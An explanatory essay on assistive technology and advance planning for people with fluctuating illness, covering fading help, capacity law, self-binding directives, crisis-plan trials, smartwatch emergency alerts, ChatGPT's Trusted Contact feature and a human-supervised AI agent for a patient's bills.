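*Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment* cites research by Verza and others in which non-acceptance accounted for 30.3% of the reasons for abandoning or not using a device. Some people reject a device because it can look like proof that they have lost their independence. Someone who expects to recover may feel this strongly, and may refuse a wheelchair that would have spared him six exhausting weeks. Offering the chair as a loan with a return date could help.

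### Help that nobody asked for

Consulting people matters partly because it avoids waste, but also because unwanted help can be a burden. Elaine Short, in *Disability Community Has Long Wrestled with 'Helpful' Technologies*, suggests looking at AI as an assistive technology and treats disabled people as experts on help, including help they didn't want. Anyone who has used a wheelchair in a crowd has probably had a well-meaning stranger grab the handles and push, taking over the steering.

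Software can do the same when it finishes Imran's sentence or books the appointment he was about to cancel. *Minor Resistance* (October 2025) describes research that attributes the abandonment of devices to a mismatch between the device and the person's needs, values and surroundings. On that view, someone who switches off a helpful feature may understand it perfectly well.

Withdrawing help can be as high-handed as imposing it. If an assistant stops reading Imran's letters aloud to make him practise, it has made a decision about his recovery that is his to make.

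### When to fade help and when to leave it alone

Fading, or gradually withdrawing help, makes sense when a skill is coming back, the person wants it back, and they can fail safely while regaining it. All three conditions hold in the case of Imran's arms.

| Situation | What the help should do |
|---|---|
| Imran is relearning to lift his arm | Fade as he improves, and return if he struggles |
| He is learning to climb stairs | Fade slowly, with someone there to catch him |
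| An assistant fills in his insurance forms | Stay, because he gains little from practising |
| A speech aid speaks for him on the ventilator | Stay at full strength, then stop when his voice returns |
| A woman with multiple sclerosis has not used voice control for two months | Stay installed and out of the way |

A rule based on performance does most harm when the user has a condition that relapses. While she is well, her hands work normally, so the software detects no errors and classifies voice control as no longer needed. If it then deletes her settings, she will have to redo them during the next relapse, when she can't type. The software should keep her settings, along with any instructions she gave while well about when to switch voice control back on.

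Even where fading is right, the person should be able to get full help back immediately. The walking robot automatically added assistance when errors grew. An AI assistant often can't measure errors so directly. It can check a sum, but it may be unable to check whether Imran has taken his tablets, so his asking fewer questions is poor evidence that he is managing.

### AI assistants that withdraw help

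Two experiments from 2026 suggest that AI assistants can cause something like slacking. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 354 people worked on fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12. They could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone.

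Removing the assistant abruptly probably contributed to the result. Some participants may have been annoyed, or may have thought three more problems were not worth the trouble. But patients lose help just as suddenly when a free trial ends or a hospital takes its tablet back, so the result is relevant to them.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested a milder approach than removing help, which was to deduct points for using it. Participants solved logic puzzles in three phases. In the second phase, some had no AI, while others could ask for AI help with either a small or a large penalty to their score. Their reward rate, a measure of how well they were doing, rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with the large penalty and 1.32 with the small one. This is the order we would expect from slacking, but the evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce even the largest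 gap, between no AI and the small penalty, about one time in ten.

Neither experiment faded the help gradually, and neither involved anyone who was ill. Charging patients for each request would also be a bad way to limit their use, because those who need the most help would pay the most. A fairer test would give people recovering from a brain injury an assistant that starts with full answers, moves to hints as they succeed, and returns to full answers whenever they ask. A second group would get full answers throughout. Three months later, researchers would compare what each group could do alone and how many people had stopped using the assistant because it annoyed them.

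## Arrangements made while well for a time of illness

People whose illness comes and goes can prepare for the next episode while they are well. Psychiatrists and lawyers have worked on such arrangements since at least the 1970s, and software designers now face the same problems they found.

Suppose Marta, a freelance translator, has bipolar disorder and has been in hospital twice. When she is manic she feels wonderful, spends thousands of pounds in a few days and refuses medication. She is well now and wants to settle who will deal with her treatment, bills and appointments next time. Her sister Ana has agreed to help.

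### Capacity for one decision at a time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* usually determines whether someone else may decide for Marta. Under the Act, she is unable to decide if she lacks any one of the abilities that make up decision-making capacity, which range from understanding information to communicating a choice. Retaining the information for only a short time doesn't by itself make her unable to decide. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it examines how a person makes the decision.

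Under section 2 of the Act, a person may lack capacity even if the cause is temporary. Nobody may conclude that Marta lacks capacity merely because she has bipolar disorder, and anyone who claims that she lacks it must show that this is more likely than not.

Capacity can also differ between decisions, as the mental health charity Mind notes in *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. On the same afternoon, Marta might be able to consent to a blood test but not to sell her flat. Software with only one setting for "well" or "ill" would misjudge her capacity for one of those decisions.

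### Powers of attorney

Marta can give Ana a lasting power of attorney, a document that lets Ana make decisions for her. One kind covers health and welfare, and Ana can use it only for decisions that Marta lacks the capacity to make. The other covers money and property, and Marta can let Ana use it as soon as the authorities have registered it or only once Marta loses capacity.

The delayed version could leave Ana trying to prove her sister's incapacity to a bank while the rent is due, even though it sounds safer. The man in the British financial regulator's example had trouble even without that extra step, because he repeatedly had to show that he could speak for his sick partner. An ordinary power of attorney would be worse still for Marta, because it lapses if she loses capacity, which is when she needs it.

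If Marta arranges nothing, a court can appoint a deputy to decide for her. East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that the deputy can be a relative, friend or professional, and that people with no family or friends get an independent advocate for decisions about serious medical treatment or a long stay in hospital. These safeguards are useful, but Marta would have no say in who filled either role.

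### Self-binding and the objection to it

A power of attorney doesn't settle what should happen if Marta becomes manic, insists that she has never felt better and refuses treatment. Some people therefore write a self-binding directive, also known as a Ulysses contract after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to untie him.

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, distinguishes these directives from two milder documents. Marta could write an ordinary psychiatric advance directive alone, and she would write a joint crisis plan with her clinical team. Only a self-binding directive lets her consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment, and she cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, but German law does not.

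The argument for self-binding is that doctors who override Marta's refusal in November would be following a decision she made in March. She has been through two episodes and knows how they end. In March she can weigh a few weeks of forced treatment against the debts and danger of a long mania, which she can't do in November.

But the person the nurses restrain in November is also Marta. She is the one who will feel the needle, and people are normally free to change their minds. She may also have learned something since March, for instance that a drug has worse side effects than she expected.

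Timing makes the disagreement harder to resolve. A directive is most useful early in an episode, before Marta has emptied her bank account, but she may still have the capacity to make her own decisions then. Once she has clearly lost that capacity, overriding her is easier to justify, but much of the damage has happened and doctors may be able to treat her without a directive. A directive that takes effect early therefore needs a stronger justification than her being ill.

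Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets this very broadly. In General Comment No 1, it calls on states to end capacity assessments and involuntary treatment, and to replace decisions made on a person's behalf with support for the person's own decisions.

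The committee still supports advance planning. According to its comment, the person should choose when a directive takes effect, and this should not depend on a finding that she lacks capacity. For example, Marta could name three nights without sleep as her trigger. Under the committee's reading, no one may force treatment on her if she then refuses. The committee's comments do not bind national courts, and the English capacity test remains in force.

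This reading protects people from doctors who mistake disagreement for illness. It also means that Marta's manic wish takes priority over her considered one whenever the two conflict, which is a strange result for a principle meant to give her control.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 were against it.

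The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 respondents gave. Of the 463 supporters among them, 411 (89%) wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One already gives staff permission to use detention if necessary, and wrote that this "gives back the power to me". Supporters were also more likely to know from experience what they might be agreeing to, since 36% had been detained, compared with 25% of opponents.

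Of the 65 opponents, 26 argued that their thinking remains valid when they are unwell. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another valued mania as a happy and productive time and expected psychiatrists to disagree. About half of the opponents worried about practical problems, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the document.

The matter is less settled than the survey results make it seem. Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and they were mostly white, female and well educated. It asked whether staff should respect a care plan that the person no longer agrees with, but did not mention force. Gergel and colleagues did exclude written answers that suggested a misunderstanding. The results are good evidence that many people want this option, but they don't show that using it improves outcomes, and they give no reason to impose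 it on someone like the respondent who enjoys mania.

### Trials of joint crisis plans

Joint crisis plans have better evidence on outcomes. Marta and her team would meet an independent facilitator and record what she wants in a crisis, such as which drugs to avoid and who should look after her cat. The plan doesn't force her to accept treatment.

In the first trial (Henderson and colleagues, 2004), 13% of the 80 people with a plan were compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of the 80 without one. This was promising enough for Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2010) to plan a much larger trial, CRIMSON (CRisis plan IMpact), which recruited 569 people with psychotic disorders in four parts of England. It found no clear effect, as 18% of people offered a plan were compulsorily admitted, compared with 20% of the others.

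*Advance decision-making in mental health* suggests that clinicians' involvement explains the difference between the two trials' results. In the first trial, the facilitator was a senior nurse whom most of the local teams knew, and most clinicians took part in the planning. In CRIMSON, the facilitators were more junior and unknown to the teams, and many clinicians were barely engaged. This explanation is plausible, but researchers thought of it after seeing the results, and the first trial was small enough for chance to have exaggerated the benefit.

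Later pooled analyses of several trials were more favourable. De Jong and colleagues (2016) found that advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 23%, and Molyneaux and colleagues (2019) found a 25% reduction for crisis plans. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise face compulsory admission, a 25% reduction would spare five of them. CRIMSON's result is compatible with a benefit this large and with no benefit.

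Crisis plans probably help somewhat, provided the people who have to follow them know about them. In *A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions*, Johnson, Birken and colleagues (2024) describe a more recent feasibility trial of crisis planning combined with monitoring after people leave hospital.

### Phones and watches that call for help

Phones and watches now offer simpler arrangements of the same kind. Marta can name emergency contacts and fill in a medical page that opens without unlocking her phone. If she takes lithium, an emergency doctor needs to know and can read it there, but so can anyone else who picks up the phone.

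A watch can also act when she can't. The table shows how three functions work in late 2026, according to Apple and Google.

| Function | What starts it | Time to respond before the call |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch fall detection | A hard fall, then about a minute without movement | 30-second countdown |
| Pixel Watch fall detection | A hard fall | About 30 seconds of waiting, then a 60-second alarm |
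| Pixel Watch loss-of-pulse detection | No pulse and no movement | About 35 seconds |

Each watch then calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message. Apple's also texts the wearer's emergency contacts after the call. Garmin's Venu 4 instead sends the wearer's live location to chosen contacts, and since September it has been able to do so all day rather than only during certain activities (Gangwar, 2026, *Garmin is bringing crucial life-saving and health features to several smartwatches*).

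If the wearer is still moving after a fall, the Apple Watch waits for her to respond and does not call for help by itself. That prevents many false alarms, but someone who is confused after hitting her head may move around but be unable to respond.

Apple turns fall detection on automatically for people aged 55 and over who have entered their age. For a younger adult with a new watch, it is on by default only during workouts, according to KBY Technologies' *Fall detection and Emergency SOS on Apple Watch and Google Pixel Watch* (2026). Marta is 38, so unless she changes the setting, a fall in the bathroom won't trigger an alert.

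An arrangement can also lapse without the user deciding to end it. Google's Safety Signal gave some subscribers emergency access to the mobile network when their watch had no phone plan of its own. In October, *Google is doing away with Safety Signal on Pixel Watch* (Washenko, 2026) reported that this access would end by December. Someone who set it up two years ago and missed the announcement could still be relying on it.

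### How often the alarms are false

Neither Apple's nor Google's support page gives a false-alarm rate for fall detection. An earlier research device in *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* detected 12 of 15 real falls among older people but gave a false alarm about once every 20 hours of use. Current watches presumably do better, and the countdown lets the wearer cancel most false alarms.

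Better figures exist for loss of pulse. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* reports one unintentional emergency call in 21.67 years of combined wear. In a test that imitated cardiac arrest by cutting off the blood supply to the arm, the watch detected about 67% of pulse losses. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) reports that in one of the studies behind these figures, the watch issued 16 alerts to check on the wearer, who cleared 15 of them.

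At that rate, a million wearers would cause about 46,000 unnecessary calls a year (1,000,000 ÷ 21.67). A million Europeans have roughly 500 to 900 cardiac arrests a year outside hospital, so false calls would outnumber real ones by at least 50 to one. But the estimate rests on a single false call, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

A longer countdown would let more people cancel, but it would delay help for those who can't. Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, measured this trade-off with 25 people whose watches gave alarms at unexpected times. When the watch vibrated, people cancelled 98.3% of alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20. If a detector gives 511 false alarms per user a year, about nine would go uncancelled with a 10-second countdown and about two with a 20-second countdown.

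Each extra 10 seconds of delay also lowers the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by about 1% in relative terms, so Hup and colleagues recommend a much shorter wait than Google's 35 seconds. Their participants were awake, expected alarms and could earn a bonus for speed. Someone asleep, or on a ski slope in thick gloves, would take longer to respond. In the winter of 2022–23, Digital Trends reported that one Colorado 911 centre had received 71 automatic crash alerts from skiers in one weekend, none of them for a real emergency. MacRumors (2023) reported that Apple had adjusted the software, but that there was no clear evidence yet that this had helped.

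A person who checks alarms before an ambulance is sent can catch many of these mistakes and spare ambulance crews unnecessary work. In *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, a Czech monitoring centre received 4,409 alarms from 216 older people. Of these alarms, 55% were accidental and only 17% needed any intervention. Most came from a button and only 300 from suspected falls, so the figures provide little evidence about automatic detection.

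False alarms are tolerable because some real alarms save lives. *Wearable saving lives*, by Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, describes a patient whose heart stopped when nobody was watching. The patient's watch detected the fall and alerted emergency contacts and the ambulance service, and the patient recovered fully.

### A trusted contact in ChatGPT

Owen, who told a chatbot at one in the morning that he couldn't see the point of anything, could have made a similar arrangement in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced this option in May for adults with personal accounts.

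1. Owen names one adult, such as his sister, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects signs of a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells Owen that it may notify her and suggests ways to contact her himself.
3. Trained staff review the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, his sister gets a short message asking her to check on him. She does not see the conversation.

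The human review should prevent some false alarms, and a mistaken message from a chatbot to a sister does less harm than a mistaken visit from the police. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect what the user is experiencing, but its announcement gives no false-alarm rate. The delay is much longer than a watch's countdown, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not an emergency service.

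People can benefit from a crisis feature only if they know about it. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that a new user saw no mention of the feature when setting up an account. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to a user in distress.

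That is the wrong time to introduce it. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that companies should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts also wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden. That belief would make it harder for Owen to nominate his sister that night.

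Owen can remove his sister at any time, including at one in the morning, so the arrangement is not self-binding. OpenAI could offer a version in which removal takes effect a day later. Some users would want that for the same reason Marta wants a directive, but it would be dangerous for someone whose trusted contact had become abusive. If OpenAI offers the delay at all, it should be optional, and a human should be able to waive it quickly.

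### An agent for Marta's bills and appointments

Marta also has routine matters to deal with while she is in hospital, such as rent, electricity bills and dental appointments. An AI agent could handle many of them for her.

The agent cannot be Marta's attorney, because English law requires an attorney to be a person or, for finances, a trust corporation. Permission that Marta gives the agent directly would also be doubtful once she lost capacity, for the same reason that an ordinary power of attorney lapses. So she gives Ana a lasting power of attorney for finances, which Ana can use as soon as it is registered, and a written instruction that Ana may use the agent. Ana is responsible for what the agent does.

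The agent starts only after Ana confirms that Marta is in hospital. It does not infer this from silence or unusual spending, since Marta might be on holiday or buying a sofa. It then messages Marta and waits 24 hours. Waiting is safer than a fast takeover here, unlike in an aircraft, because a late electricity bill costs a few pounds, while a mistaken start gives software access to a healthy woman's money. If Marta objects, the agent stays off. Ana may then pay the rent herself if Marta lacks the capacity to decide about it, but software should not judge Marta's capacity.

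Marta sets the limits while she is well.

| Task | The agent may | Ana must approve | The agent may never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | Pay listed companies up to 20% above the usual amount | Larger bills and changed bank details | Borrow money or add a new payee |
| Appointments | Move those that clash with the stay | Cancellations | Cancel psychiatric care or consent to treatment |
| Messages | Send clients the notice Marta wrote | Any other reply | Mention her diagnosis |

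Her bank also caps the agent's payments at £1,200 a month, so that a mistake or a fraudulent email can't empty the account. In the first week, the agent pays £850 in rent and a £91 electricity bill, which is under the £96 limit based on her usual bill of £80. When a £140 water bill arrives with new bank details, the agent asks Ana, who rings the company on the number from an old bill. If Ana doesn't answer within two days, the agent asks the company for more time instead of paying.

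Marta can stop the agent or tighten its limits immediately, however ill she is, but from hospital she cannot loosen them without Ana's approval. This limited self-binding doesn't require anyone to assess her capacity. She can still spend her own money through her bank, so the arrangement would not protect her from a manic shopping spree. She would have to arrange that protection separately with her bank or Ana.

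The assistant logs every action and the reason for it in plain sentences. Marta can read the whole log at any time. Ana can see payments and appointment times but not what the appointments are for, and clients and hospital staff can see none of it. Ana gets a weekly summary and the requests that need her approval. If she got a message about every payment, she would probably stop reading them.

Marta may not have recovered when she is discharged, so she takes back each task when she is ready. On the day she comes home, she gets a one-page list of what the agent paid, what it moved and what is still waiting. The agent's authority ends 14 days after discharge unless she renews it. Either way, it ends 60 days after it started unless Ana renews it during a longer stay. The bank cancels the agent's access when its authority ends, so nobody has to remember to switch it off.

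Marta confirms or changes the instructions once a year so that they don't become outdated, a worry many people raised in the bipolar survey. She and Ana could also rehearse for a week while Marta is well, with a £20 limit and one deliberately suspicious bill. If the agent pays the bill, or Ana can't find the button to refuse it, they will have time to fix the problem.
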